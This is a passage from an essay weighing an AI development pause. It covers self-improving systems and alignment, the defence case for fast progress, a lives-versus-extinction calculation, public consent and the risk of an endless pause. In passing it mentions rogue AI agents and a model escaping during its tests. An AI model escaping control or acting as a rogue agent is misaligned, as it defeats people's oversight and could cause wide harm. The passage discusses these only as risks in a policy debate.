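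Some people hope that AI itself will solve alignment. Fortune (2026) reports that self-improving systems might find new ways to make AI follow human intentions, but that many safety experts fear capabilities would grow much faster than safety. OpenAI has admitted that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. This hope therefore also depends on a forecast that people will keep control of stronger models until those models make AI safe.

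Pachocki considers defense the best argument for training much smarter models quickly. Defenders need strong AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents, and he thinks they have only a short time to tighten the security of critical systems. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Organizations that use Mythos 5 would keep it during a pause and lose only the improvements that a later model might bring, such as better patches or faster checking of reports. That loss may be small for now, because many of them are held back more by a shortage of people to make repairs than by weak models. It would grow if attackers could get a better model from a developer outside the pause. The drawback of a limited exception for defensive models is that a model that repairs software well will usually also be useful for breaking it.

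### Lives, risk and consent

A pause also delays whatever good the next models would do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay could lead to 20 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a pause would save that many lives on average if it lowered the risk of human extinction by a quarter of a percentage point.

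The calculation depends entirely on its assumptions. AI might prevent far fewer deaths than assumed, treatments would still have to go through clinical trials, and models below the limit could do much of the medical research during a pause. And nobody can measure the risk of extinction to within a quarter of a percentage point, let alone the effect of a pause on it.

Even with perfect forecasts, people would disagree about how much to count the lives of those who might be born later, which extinction would prevent. Someone who gives those lives much weight will accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today, many of whom will die without better medicine. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting on that basis. For many of the assumptions he tries,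 the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, though this would not protect anyone from a model that escapes during its tests.

Consent is a separate value. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, argued in the 2023 debate that people worried about AI should take their case to the public instead of relying on influence inside laboratories. In a poll the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. Polls can measure public support for a pause, although the answers depend on the wording and few people have thought about what they would give up under one. A poll also can't settle whether a majority in one country should decide for everyone else.

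Matthew Barnett, an economics researcher, worried that a pause might never end. He thought an indefinite pause would require a powerful worldwide authority, which could itself be dangerous. This objection applies more to the Statement on Superintelligence than to the 2023 letter, because scientists might never reach the consensus the statement requires. A six-month pause, by contrast, could expire before anyone had made AI safer. OpenAI's approach of tying each step to a demonstrated safeguard avoids both problems in principle, but only if someone outside the company decides whether the demonstration is good enough.
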